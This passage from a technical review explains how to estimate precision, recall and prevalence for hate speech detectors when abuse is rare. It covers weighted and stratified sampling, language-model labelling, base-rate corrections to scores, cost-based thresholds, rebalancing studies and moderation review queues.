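With 2,000 labels, splitting lowers the top of the range, because eight hateful posts in the upper band are good evidence that the detector missed at least 300. It does not raise the bottom, because even with no hate found in 1,000 low-scoring posts, there could still be about 3,300 hateful ones among the 900,000. Only more labels in the lower band can rule that out.

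With 10,000 labels, splitting narrows the range from 29 points to 23. In the last row, each band gets labels in proportion to its size times the square root of the fraction of its posts that are hateful, which is the most efficient division for counting missed hate. For a margin of ±5 points, the same approach reduces the number of labels needed from 85,000 to about 52,000. The size of the reduction depends on how well the score ranks the posts the detector missed.

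#### Weighting at Pinterest

A team can also give every post its own chance of selection instead of grouping posts into bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times the sum of its risk score and a small constant, so even posts with a risk score near zero can be selected. The estimate divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection.

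In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues do not disclose the actual rates, but they ran a simulation with a base rate of 0.5%. In that simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46% with 10,000 labels.

Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled got enormous weights. Degrading the score widened the intervals less, by 27% and 63%, and the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. The weights therefore stay valid when the model behind the score is poor, but the estimates become less certain.

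### Posts with no chance of selection

Weighting cannot correct for posts that had no chance of entering the sample. Rahman and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which a list of hate words catches some hateful posts and misses others. The missed posts have an inclusion probability of zero, and a post's weight is the inverse of that probability, so they cannot be given one. In NaijaHate, even a perfectly weighted keyword sample would measure recall only on the 6% of hateful tweets that contain a search keyword.

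Pooling has the same gap. In Rahman and colleagues' design, tweets that all 25 models scored below the threshold could not be selected. Their sample represents the pool fairly, but recall measured on it excludes any hate that all 25 models missed. Labelling some random tweets from outside the pool, and publishing the sizes of the pool and the remainder, would have made it possible to estimate recall over all the tweets.

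Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give the general requirement: for any measure, every item that can affect it must have some chance of selection. Precision depends on the flagged posts, recall on the abusive posts, and F1 on both. Nobody knows beforehand which unflagged posts are abusive, so in practice estimating recall or F1 requires giving every post a chance of selection.

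#### Can old datasets be weighted?

Weighting also requires a record of how each post got into the sample. Many published datasets lack one, including Waseem and Hovy's.

Some newer datasets, including NaijaHate and GENDIS, keep their random part separate. Majumdar and colleagues report results on random Bluesky posts separately from results on posts that Bluesky had flagged. A reader can use the random posts alone. Weighting the two Bluesky sets together would also require the number of posts Bluesky flagged in each category, because the researchers drew the flagged posts evenly from nine categories.

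Founta and colleagues mixed 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 boosted ones before sending them to annotators, and they mention no marker that tells the two apart. But they publish the boosting rule, which uses a public sentiment program and two public word lists, so anyone can apply it to the 80,000 tweets. A tweet that fails the rule must come from the random part.

Tweets that pass the rule could come from either part of the sample, but we can weight them by counting how many pass. Suppose 10,700 of the 80,000 pass. About 700 of these must come from the random part, so the rule matches 1% of the stream. Each passing tweet then gets a weight of 700 / 10,700, or 0.065, and every other tweet gets a weight of 1.

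This calculation assumes that the boosted tweets were a random selection of those that passed. It is also fragile, since the weight would drop by about 40%, to 0.038, if the current word lists missed 300 of the passing tweets. A column in the data file giving the source of each tweet would have avoided the problem.

### Recomputing precision at another base rate

A reader with only the published results can recalculate a detector's precision from its recall, its false positive rate and a more realistic base rate. The result is a single number, which can hide a lot of uncertainty.

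Suppose a detector finds 70% of the abusive posts in a test set and wrongly flags 10 of its 2,000 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.5%. At a base rate of 0.29%, the formula gives a precision of 29%. But the 95% interval for 10 in 2,000 runs from 0.27% to 0.92%, so precision could be anywhere from 43% down to 18%. If a third of the original test set were abusive, the same uncertainty would move precision on that set by about a point in either direction.

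The same adjustment works for a whole precision-recall curve and for average precision. It gives all abusive posts one weight and all harmless posts another, so that abusive posts' share of the total weight equals the chosen base rate. In a test set of 300 abusive and 700 harmless posts, adjusted to a base rate of 0.29%, one harmless post counts as much as 147 abusive ones. A detector that finds all 300 abusive posts has an adjusted precision of 67% if it wrongly flags one harmless post and 50% if it wrongly flags two. Test sets built for detecting hate therefore tend to have too few harmless posts for this adjustment to be reliable.

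The adjustment also assumes that both the abusive and the harmless posts in the test set resemble those in the stream. The assumption about harmless posts failed badly for Gemini 3.5 on the posts that Bluesky had flagged.

A partial fix is to measure the false positive rate on random posts from the stream, almost all of which are harmless, and take only recall from the enriched set. The recall may still be wrong, but that usually distorts precision less, because a recall that is 20% too high makes precision at most 20% too high, while a false positive rate can easily be off by a factor of ten. A team that can run the detector on the stream can instead estimate precision directly by labeling a sample of flagged posts.

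### Mixing in harmless posts

A team can also build test sets with a realistic share of abuse. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) did this for phishing, where criminals imitate the websites of banks and other companies to steal passwords. They found that existing phishing test sets were often half phishing. From their own collection they made 975 test sets with five base rates between 0.05% and 5%, and one large set with 24%.

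A set with a base rate of 0.05% contains very few phishing pages, so its score is mostly luck. The researchers therefore increased the number of sets at each base rate until the average error was precise to within 1%. They tested four detectors, including a text-embedding model trained on their data and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without any training examples. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the precision formula to the trained model's result at 24%.

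| Base rate | Test sets | Average precision, trained model | Average precision, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained model's precision at 90% recall | The same, predicted from the 24% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 97.5% | – |
| 5% | 5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 29 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| 0.5% | 59 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| 0.1% | 296 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 15.6% | 10.8% |
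| 0.05% | 586 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 8.9% | 5.7% |

The best argument for such test sets is that the two detectors look similar at 24% and very different at 0.05%. The ranking of detectors also depends on the measure. Gemini had the lowest average precision of the four detectors at 0.05%, but its precision at 90% recall (3.9%) was more than twice that of the two simplest models.

The formula reproduces the measured precision almost exactly down to a base rate of 0.5%. The mixed sets draw on the same pages as the large set, so they add no new information at those rates. At the two lowest rates, the measured averages are higher than the formula predicts. This is probably because averaging precision over many tiny sets gives a higher figure than computing it on all of them pooled. A set with no false alarms scores 100%, and an unlucky set cannot fall far enough below the average to offset it. The formula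 is probably the better estimate of precision at these rates.

A test set with a realistic ratio can also contain unrealistic pages. The harmless pages in *PhreshPhish* match ordinary browsing well, because most of them come from the browsing records of over six million users of a security product. But the team then made the test harder by dropping some of the phishing pages that a classifier had recognised with high confidence, removing near-duplicates, and adding about 1,000 genuine pages from the brands that phishers imitate most. These changes make sense for comparing detectors, but they mean that 0.61 does not predict how well the best detector would do in a browser.

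In such a set for hate speech, the random posts are not all harmless. At a base rate of 0.29%, 10,000 random posts contain about 29 hateful ones. If a team assumes that all 10,000 are harmless and adds 29 known hateful posts to reach a realistic rate, about half of the hateful posts in the set will have the wrong label, and a perfect detector would have a measured precision of about 50%. The team has to label the random posts, or at least every one that a tested detector flags.

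### Choosing the posts that matter most

Dividing posts into bands is a simple way to concentrate labelling where it is most informative. Importance sampling does this post by post. It gives each post an inclusion probability chosen to make the final estimate as precise as possible, then weights each labelled post by the inverse of that probability.

Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, worked out the best probabilities for F1 and related measures. Marchant and Rubinstein later gave a formula that covers many more measures. For F1 and a post that has probability q of being abusive, it makes the chance of selection proportional to

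- √(q(1 − F1)² + (1 − q)(F1/2)²) if the detector flags the post
- (F1/2) × √q if it does not

With an F1 of 0.5, a flagged post with a 50% chance of being abusive gets a value of 0.40. An unflagged post with a 1% chance gets 0.025, and one with a 0.01% chance gets 0.0025. Because of the square root, an unflagged post that is 100 times less likely to be abusive than another is only ten times less likely to enter the sample.

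Nobody knows F1 or q in advance, so the method starts from the detector's scores. *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models* (Sawade, 2013) tested it on a spam filter. To match the accuracy of 800 randomly sampled labels, it needed fewer than 100 for precision, 150 for recall and 180 for F1. On news articles, its advantage over random sampling was greatest for the rarest topics.

Relying on the detector's scores can make estimates worse when those scores are overconfident. Sawade also tested a crude classifier that was almost certain of some of its wrong answers. The method rarely selected these posts, and random sampling gave better estimates of the error rate. Hate speech detectors are prone to the same problem because they tend to give low scores to hate without familiar words. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every post reduces the problem.

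Marchant and Rubinstein reduce the dependence on the initial scores by labelling in batches and updating the estimates of q after each batch. They tested this on seven datasets, none of them about abuse, simulating the labelling 1,000 times for each. With 2,000 labels, their method estimated F1 with the smallest error, or tied for the smallest, on six of the seven. On a product-matching dataset with one match for every 1,075 non-matches, random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times larger than their method did. Precision-recall curves from 5,000 random labels varied so much that they called them essentially useless. On a balanced set of tweets labelled for sentiment, random sampling did about as well as the more complex methods.

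A sample chosen to measure one detector's F1 is less suitable for measuring another's. If the second detector flags posts that the first scored as safe, those posts will be scarce in the sample and have very large weights. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest drawing a fixed share of the sample purely at random. If that share is a fifth, no post can have more than five times the weight it would have in a random sample of the same size. For a public test set that many teams will use, the random share is well worth the labels it uses.

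### Labels from language models

Language models can label posts for a fraction of what people charge. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers for hate speech on TikTok trained on either 3,800 human labels or 24,774 labels from a language model, which cost a tenth as much. With labels from an OpenAI model, three of the four classifiers scored higher on macro-F1 than their counterparts trained on human labels. However, these labels were used for training, where scattered errors can partly cancel out. Every error in a test set directly affects the score.

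Dobi and colleagues calculate how serious this is for rare content. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating items, and the model correctly labels 90% of these but also mislabels 0.1% of harmless items. The measured prevalence would be 90% too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false positives. People check a random subset of each day's sample, and the team corrects the estimate when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. With these checks, the model's labels cost about 95% less than human review.

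Prediction-powered inference combines many model labels with a few human ones without assuming that the model is accurate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which is about evaluating generated text rather than abuse, gives the general form:

estimate = λ × (average model label on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the small set

With λ = 1, this estimate is the model's count plus a correction for its mistakes. Suppose a model labels 100,000 unflagged posts and calls 0.4% of them hateful. People then label another 2,000. The model calls eight of these hateful, and the people agree on two and find no others. The model overcounts by 6 in 2,000, or 0.3%, so the corrected estimate is 0.1%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the model is.

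The estimate is unbiased but not necessarily precise. The correction depends on six disagreements, and a count of six varies more than a count of two, the number of hateful posts that people found. In this example, λ = 1 would give a wider interval than the human labels alone. A smaller λ makes the estimate rely less on the model, and at the best λ the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone.

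For rare content, the method can save a share of human labels roughly equal to the model's precision times its recall. Gemini 3.5 had 55% precision and 67% recall on random Bluesky posts, so the method could save about a third of the labels. If the target were as rare as hate on Twitter, the model's precision would be about 13%, and the method would save less than a tenth of the labels.

Models seem more useful for deciding what people should label. In the earlier example, suppose a model with Gemini 3.5's error rates read all 990,000 unflagged posts. It would mark about 13,500 of them as hateful, including 663 of the 990 that the detector had missed. If the team sampled the marked posts heavily and the rest lightly, it would need about 40,000 human labels for a margin of ±5 points, compared with 52,000 when splitting by the detector's score. The 40,000 figure is probably too low, because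 posts that one detector missed are likely to be harder than average for another. But the weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the model does badly. Reading a million posts is feasible, since Pinterest's system processes that many items a day.

### Building a weighted test set

A dataset builder could put these methods together as follows.

1. Collect a large random sample of the stream, without a keyword filter. Record how many posts each cleaning step removes, such as dropping retweets or spam.
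2. Score every post with several different detectors, including a language model with the same definition of abuse that the annotators will use. Give each post the highest of its scores, after putting the scores on a common scale.
3. Sort the posts into bands by score, with the lowest band containing everything that no detector found suspicious. No post may fall outside the bands.
4. Label a few hundred posts per band to get a rough abuse rate. Divide the rest of the budget in proportion to each band's size times the square root of its rate. If the pilot finds no abuse in the lowest band, assume a small rate instead of zero.
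5. Draw posts at random within each band, and hide the band from the annotators so that it does not influence their labels. Have someone review every post that at least one annotator marked as abusive.
6. Publish the band, the band's size and the weight alongside each post.
7. Calculate precision, recall and F1 with the weights. For confidence intervals, use the bootstrap, drawing posts with replacement separately within each band.

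With 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 labels and the hate distributed as in the earlier example, the plan would look like this:

| Band | Posts | Labels | Hateful posts expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 10,000 scores | 10,000 | 1,400 | 280 | 7.1 |
| Next 90,000 | 90,000 | 2,800 | 22 | 32 |
| All others | 900,000 | 5,800 | 2 | 155 |

The enriched set would contain about 304 hateful posts, compared with 30 in a random sample of 10,000. For a detector that flags the highest band, the margin of error would be about ±2 points on precision and ±12 on recall, compared with ±8 and ±17 for the random sample. Most of the remaining uncertainty about recall comes from the two hateful posts in the lowest band. Any leftover money is best spent labeling more posts from that band, even though annotators will read nearly 3,000 harmless posts for each hateful one they find.

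## Where should the threshold be set when abuse is rare?

A weighted test set gives precision and recall at every threshold, but someone still has to choose one. Most text classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, and the usual default is to flag posts that score above 0.5. That makes sense if the score is the probability that the post is abusive. But when a detector trained on enriched data runs on a real stream, its scores are usually much higher than that probability.

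### Correcting scores for the base rate

A classifier learns from its training data which words go with abuse and how common abuse is. If a third of the training posts are hateful, a post whose text gives no clue gets a score of about 0.33. In a random stream of Nigerian tweets, the right score for such a post is 0.0016. For other posts, clues in the text raise or lower the score from the same wrong starting point.

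The correction works on odds:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (real odds of abuse / training odds of abuse)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) uses Bayes' theorem to derive a correction for a changed base rate. For a detector trained on NaijaHate's keyword sample, which is 33% hateful, the training odds are 33 to 67, or 0.49, and the real odds are 0.0016, so the correction divides the detector's odds by about 300. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 0.029, or a probability of about 3%.

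| Score from a detector trained on 33% hateful posts | Probability at a base rate of 0.7% | At 0.29% | At 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 37% | 24% |
| 0.999 | 93% | 86% | 76% |

When 0.16% of posts are hateful, a post is more likely than not to be hateful only if its score is above 0.997. Correcting the scores for this base rate keeps the posts in the same order, so average precision and ROC AUC do not change.

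Dividing a classifier's odds by a constant to correct for a lower base rate relies on the same strong assumption as recomputing precision for another base rate. Both assume that the hateful posts in the enriched data resemble the hateful posts in the stream, and that the harmless posts do too. Saerens and colleagues point out that this holds when researchers choose training examples by label alone, as medical researchers do when they recruit 50 people with a disease and 50 without. A keyword search breaks the assumption because it chooses posts by their content. The classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets flagged about 70% of tweets that mentioned football or sport. Dividing all its odds by the same number would not change the ranking, so those harmless tweets would still rank above a good deal of real abuse.

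The score must also be an accurate probability at the training base rate, but neural networks are often too confident, especially on unfamiliar text. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) calculated how confident three hate speech detectors should be before a platform accepts their decisions without a human check. For all three, the best threshold was much higher on data from a new source than on data from their training source.

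A team with labelled posts from the stream can avoid both problems by recalibrating, which means fitting a curve that maps each detector score to the share of posts at that score that are abusive. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. If the labelled posts come from an enriched sample, the fit has to use their sampling weights.

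#### When nobody knows the base rate

Saerens and colleagues also offer a method for estimating the base rate from unlabelled posts. It starts with the training base rate, corrects every score, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a neural network on equal classes and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7%. The older approach, which for two classes amounts to the Rogan-Gladen correction, estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the 14.7% estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share.

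Shares below 10% were not tested. If the true base rate of hate speech is 0.16%, overestimating it by one percentage point gives more than seven times the real value, so it is safer to estimate the rate from a labelled random sample. The estimate from NaijaHate's sample is between 0.12% and 0.22%, and at that base rate a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 2% to 4% probability of hate speech.

### What a false alarm and a miss cost

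Once the scores are real probabilities, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Call the cost of a false alarm c_FP and the cost of a miss c_FN. If a post has probability q of being abusive, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general version that also includes the costs of correct decisions. The base rate does not appear in the rule because it is already part of q. It does strongly affect the threshold on the raw score, as this table for the same detector shows.

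| Costs | Threshold for the corrected probability | Threshold for the raw score at a base rate of 0.16% |
|---|---|---|
| A miss is nine times as bad | 10% | 0.972 |
| Both are equally bad | 50% | 0.997 |
| A false alarm is nine times as bad | 90% | 0.9996 |

Even when teams hold very different views about how harmful each type of mistake is, the resulting raw thresholds all fall within the top 3% of the scale, so a team that tries only 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 will miss all of these thresholds.

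Few studies have tried to measure the costs of wrongly moderating a harmless post and of missing an abusive one. Lammerts and colleagues surveyed 160 regular social media users about a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Half of the participants could answer with any number, so that one mistake could count as three times as bad as another, and the other half used a 100-level scale. On average, participants minded moderation of a harmless post more than a missed hateful one. By the cost rule, that puts the threshold for acting on a post above 50%. But the participants were crowdworkers, not people the hateful tweets attacked, who might well weigh the two mistakes differently.

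Many researchers choose the threshold with the best F1, which implicitly sets the relative cost of misses and false alarms. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of abusive posts. Flagging one more post that has probability q of being abusive adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if q is more than half the current F1. With accurate probabilities, the best threshold is therefore half the best F1. The best F1 for NaijaHate's strongest model was about 0.4 on random tweets, so its threshold would be 20%, which treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. For a detector with an F1 of 0.8, the threshold would be 40% and a miss would count as only 1.5 times as bad, even though the harm is the same. The equal-error threshold that Wulczyn and colleagues used for counting attacks on Wikipedia doesn't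 reflect costs either.

### Rebalancing the training data

Researchers often respond to rare abuse by changing the training data. Oversampling copies abusive examples, undersampling removes harmless ones, and SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) creates artificial abusive examples between real ones. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but makes mistakes on abusive examples count for more during training.

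Elkan proved that rebalancing the training data mainly moves the threshold. If a team keeps only one in nine harmless examples, a threshold of 0.5 on the new model is equivalent to 0.1 on the old one. Elkan found little reason to expect rebalancing to improve the decisions of Bayesian classifiers or decision trees. He recommended training on the data as they are and then setting the threshold from the costs of errors.

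Rebalancing also changes the training odds in the correction formula. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a model trained with class weights behaves as if the weights were the base rate. If the weights make the two classes count equally, the implied training odds are 1 to 1, whatever the real mix. At a base rate of 0.16%, a score of 0.9 from such a model would mean a 1.4% chance of hate.

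Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes simulations in which models trained on rebalanced data greatly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome. Rebalancing did not improve ROC AUC, and moving the threshold improved the balance between false positives and false negatives just as much. A study of 1,566 prediction models on health records found much the same.

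Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how rebalancing affects calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and real frequencies, on five general datasets. Calibration error was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. F1 rose slightly, from 0.530 to 0.546 with SMOTE and 0.555 with undersampling, so a researcher who looked only at F1 would have missed the problem. On the dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling left about 50 training examples and raised calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Recalibrating the SMOTE models cut their error to about 0.02. The odds formula does not correct the probabilities from SMOTE models, because the artificial examples change what the rare class looks like as well as its size.

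#### Results for abusive language

*A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) compared ten remedies on eight English datasets, using the language model BERT. The table shows the average macro-F1 for some of the remedies.

| Method | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 74.0 |
| Oversampling | 74.6 |
| Focal loss (more weight on hard examples) | 74.5 |
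| Undersampling | 74.2 |
| Class weighting | 74.1 |
| Moving the threshold | 73.8 |

Retraining the same model with a different random seed often changed its score on a single dataset by more than these gaps, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method gave a significant boost. The gains were sometimes larger for a rare class. For example, oversampling raised F1 for hate speech from 40 to 44 on Davidson and colleagues' tweets.

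Zhang and colleagues found that moving the threshold was no better than doing nothing, but their test has little bearing on a real stream. They divided each class's probability by its share of the training data, which makes the model flag more posts. Their test sets had about the same mix as their training sets, with 7% to 13% abuse in the five two-class datasets. A detector trained on 10% abuse and used on a stream with 0.3% needs its threshold moved in the opposite direction, so that it flags fewer posts.

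Newer and larger models do not seem to need rebalancing either. Nge, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, combined SMOTE with class weighting for six models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On a merged dataset of about 54,700 posts, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy moved from 87.9% to 88.0%. On a dataset with a lot of implicit hate, accuracy fell for every model, including a drop from 69.4% to 47.5% for the small model DistilBERT. Some models may have lost accuracy just because they flagged more posts, as gpt-oss-20b's macro-F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.57 on that dataset. But DistilBERT's macro-F1 and ROC AUC also fell, and the lower ROC AUC means that rebalancing made its ranking of posts worse too.

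RoBERTa showed the reverse on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Its ROC AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 while its macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.78, which would be expected if it ranked posts better but the threshold was now in the wrong place. The neural models' results come from a single random split, so chance may explain some of these changes.

The largest gain that Nge and colleagues report is probably an error. When they added altered copies of the rarer posts, a simple word-counting model's accuracy on Stormfront rose from 89.7% to 98.2%, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.98. Accuracy and macro-F1 are that close only when the test classes are about the same size, yet hate makes up about 11% of the Stormfront data. The test posts must have included altered copies, probably of posts that the model had trained on. Arango and colleagues found the same kind of leak in an earlier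 detector.

### Removing posts or sending them to people

A platform can remove a flagged post automatically or send it to a moderator. In NaijaHate, no threshold gave both precision and recall above 50%, so automatic removal would either delete at least as many harmless tweets as hateful ones or miss at least half of the hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues therefore considered human review, in which the detector only selects tweets for moderators to read.

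The cost rule changes for review. A moderator who reads a harmless post wastes a few seconds, and nobody loses a post. Reading costs the same amount r whether or not the post is hateful, so if moderators always judge correctly, reviewing a post is worthwhile when

q > r / c_FN

If a team is willing to read 100 posts to catch one hateful one, the threshold for review is a 1% probability, q, that a post is hateful. Automatic removal is better than review only when the expected harm of a wrongful removal, (1 − q) × c_FP, is less than the burden of one review, r. If a wrongful removal is as bad as 100 reviews, q must be above 99%. The team would then leave posts below 1% alone, remove those above 99% and read the rest.

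*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses the same three actions for hate speech. It chooses the two thresholds that send the fewest posts to review while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The 10% limit is far too loose for a real stream. At a base rate of 0.29%, every 100,000 posts would include only 290 hateful ones, and a system at that limit would flag 9,971 harmless ones. Requiring a minimum precision for automatic flags would work better.

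#### How much there is to read

In 2023 Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day. Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing the 1% with the highest scores, about 9,200 tweets, would catch 60% of the hateful ones. Reviewing 10% would catch 76%. The rates imply the following for an average day:

| Tweets, from highest to lowest score | Number | Hateful | Tweets read per hateful tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
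| Top 1% | 9,200 | 880 | 10 |
| Next 9% | 82,800 | 240 | 350 |
| Other 90% | 828,000 | 350 | 2,300 |

Reviewing the first 1% catches a lot of hate for little reading. At ten seconds a tweet, it takes about 26 hours a day, which a handful of moderators could manage. Reviewing 10% takes 256 hours a day and catches another 16 percentage points of the hateful tweets. A team willing to read 100 posts per hateful one would stop somewhere in the second band, where the average is 350. Because the sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, the 76% could be between about 62% and 85%.

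HateDay reports worse results. Tonneau and colleagues used the best public detector for each language or country, and reviewing the top 1% of tweets caught only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of tweets. Even at 10%, the share caught was 70% to 90% in most samples, and 40% in Turkish. One likely reason for the gap between the two papers at 1% is that the NaijaHate team trained its detectors on Nigerian tweets, while most HateDay detectors had no training on local data.

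Ten percent of a day's tweets is 19,300 in Kenya and 5.1 million in English. Reviewing the English tweets at ten seconds each would take about 14,000 hours, or some 1,800 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers would also see a great deal of hate, which Tonneau and colleagues warn can harm them.

### Measures for a review queue

When moderators can read only a fixed number of posts, the detector doesn't need a threshold. It ranks the posts, and moderators read from the top. Two measures suit this setup. Recall at a fixed review budget is the share of all abusive posts that moderators read, such as the 60% for NaijaHate's top 1%. Precision among the top-ranked posts is the share of the posts they read that are abusive. Both depend only on the order of the posts, so inflated scores and badly placed thresholds don't affect them.

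For a given base rate and budget, precision can be calculated from recall, and vice versa. The 60% recall in NaijaHate's top 1% corresponds to a precision of 9.6%. A perfect ranking would reach only 16%, because there are not enough hateful tweets to fill the top 1%. HateDay labelled 1.7% of Indian tweets as hateful, so there even a perfect ranking would have a recall of at most 59% in the top 1%. Both measures are easier to judge next to their best possible values.

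The budget should be a share of the stream rather than a fixed number of posts. The top 50 of HateDay's 20,000 posts are the top 0.25%. In a day's English tweets, the top 0.25% would be well over 100,000 posts, and precision among the first 50 would be a poor estimate of precision across the rest.

A fixed budget also fails on unusual days. The tweets to footballers included about 360 abusive ones on an average day and 2,903 on 7 November 2021. A team able to read 500 tweets a day could in principle catch all the abuse on the average day, but at most 17% of it on 7 November. With a fixed threshold, the number of flagged tweets would rise several times over on such a day, and moderators would fall behind. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) combines the two approaches. It sets one threshold for automatic action and another for review, choosing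 the pair that does the most good while keeping the expected number of reviews within what the team can handle.

### Reports, account histories and views

Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that platforms have better information than outside researchers. Platforms have private detectors, user reports, lists of banned words, and records of each account's past posts and contacts. They could use these to catch more hate with the same number of reviews.

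The odds formula shows how much a report might add. Suppose users are 50 times as likely to report a hateful tweet as a harmless one. A report would then raise the chance that a random Nigerian tweet is hateful from 0.16% to about 7%, not far from the 9.6% among the detector's top 1%. An account's history could have a similar effect, since a few accounts often write much of the abuse. But users probably report the same blatant posts that detectors find easily, so the effects of a report and a detector's score can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Tweets that nobody notices will also get few reports, and two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the 2026 follow-up to HateDay had no engagement after ten minutes.

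A more basic objection is that recall counts every hateful post equally, while platforms mainly try to reduce views of harmful posts. A team that caught only 30% of hateful posts might prevent most of the views if it found the popular ones early. Tonneau and colleagues agree that views are arguably the better measure of harm, but they had no view counts.

Taking views into account changes the order of the queue. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) models a moderation queue of posts flagged by users and automatic filters. It measures the harm of leaving a post in the queue by the expected number of rule-breaking views, which depends on the post's popularity as well as the chance that it breaks the rules. Suppose one post has a 60% chance of being hateful and will get 20 more views, while another has a 5% chance and will get 10,000. The expected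 number of hateful views is 12 for the first and 500 for the second, so a moderator should read the second post first, even though ranking by a detector's score would put it far lower.

Ranking by views can also put serious threats at the bottom of the queue. A threat sent directly to one footballer may get a single view, from the person it threatens. A platform that wants to catch such posts has to give them a higher c_FN than one based on views, or put them in a separate queue.

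## What do published accuracy figures say about detectors in use?

Outsiders can rarely run a platform's detector or watch its review queue, so they judge the detector by the figures that developers and companies publish. Most of these figures are calculated correctly, but many were measured on a mix of posts unlike the one the detector meets in use, and others are percentages of a different total than readers assume.

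### Research papers

Ngo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Detecting Online Abusive Language*, report about 99% precision, recall, accuracy, F1 and ROC AUC for a detector built on the language model BERT. They tested it on 349,834 items, of which 77,620 (22%) were abusive, and write that this mix "reflects real-world conditions". That 22% is over 70 times the average share of hate on Twitter.

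The test was five-fold cross-validation on the pooled data, so every source in the test data was also in the training data. The researchers also published the counts behind their scores, which few papers do. In a fifth of the data, the detector found 15,307 of 15,524 abusive items (a recall of 98.6%) and wrongly flagged 138 of 54,443 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.25%). The middle column of the table uses these rates to calculate precision.

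| Base rate | Precision with the published error rates | Precision if all false alarms were YouTube comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 73% | 43% |
| 0.29% | 53% | 23% |
| 0.16% | 38% | 14% |

The last column accounts for how the researchers built the pool. The pool combines YouTube comments in Romanised Urdu (half of them abusive), online chats (2% abusive) and a few thousand dark web posts. About 95% of the abusive items are YouTube comments, while 71% of the harmless ones are chats, so the detector can correctly label most harmless items just by recognising that they are chats. If all 138 false positives were YouTube comments, the false positive rate on those comments would be 0.94%, nearly four times the published average.

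The totals also look wrong, because the three sources contain 80,119 abusive items, 2,499 more than the paper's total. The dark web collection has 2,500 abusive posts, so the researchers may have counted all but one of them as harmless, or even trained the detector to classify them as harmless.

Readers of papers without such counts can work out the false positive rate F from the precision P, the recall R and the test set's share of abuse p:

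F = R × p / (1 − p) × (1 − P) / P

This works only if the precision is reported to enough decimal places. A precision reported as 99% could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%. For this test set, the false positive rate would then be between 0.14% and 0.43%, and precision at a base rate of 0.16% would be between 27% and 53%.

In *Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech*, De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen (2018) described a weaker detector, but more cautiously. They collected 49,311 tweets from 367 accounts they had identified as jihadist. For contrast, they used 35,166 tweets from 66 accounts that discuss subjects such as Islam and Syria without spreading hate, plus 15,000 random tweets. Precision and recall were both 82% on 45,000 hateful and 45,000 harmless tweets. The researchers warned that a real stream would probably contain thousands of harmless tweets for every hateful one.

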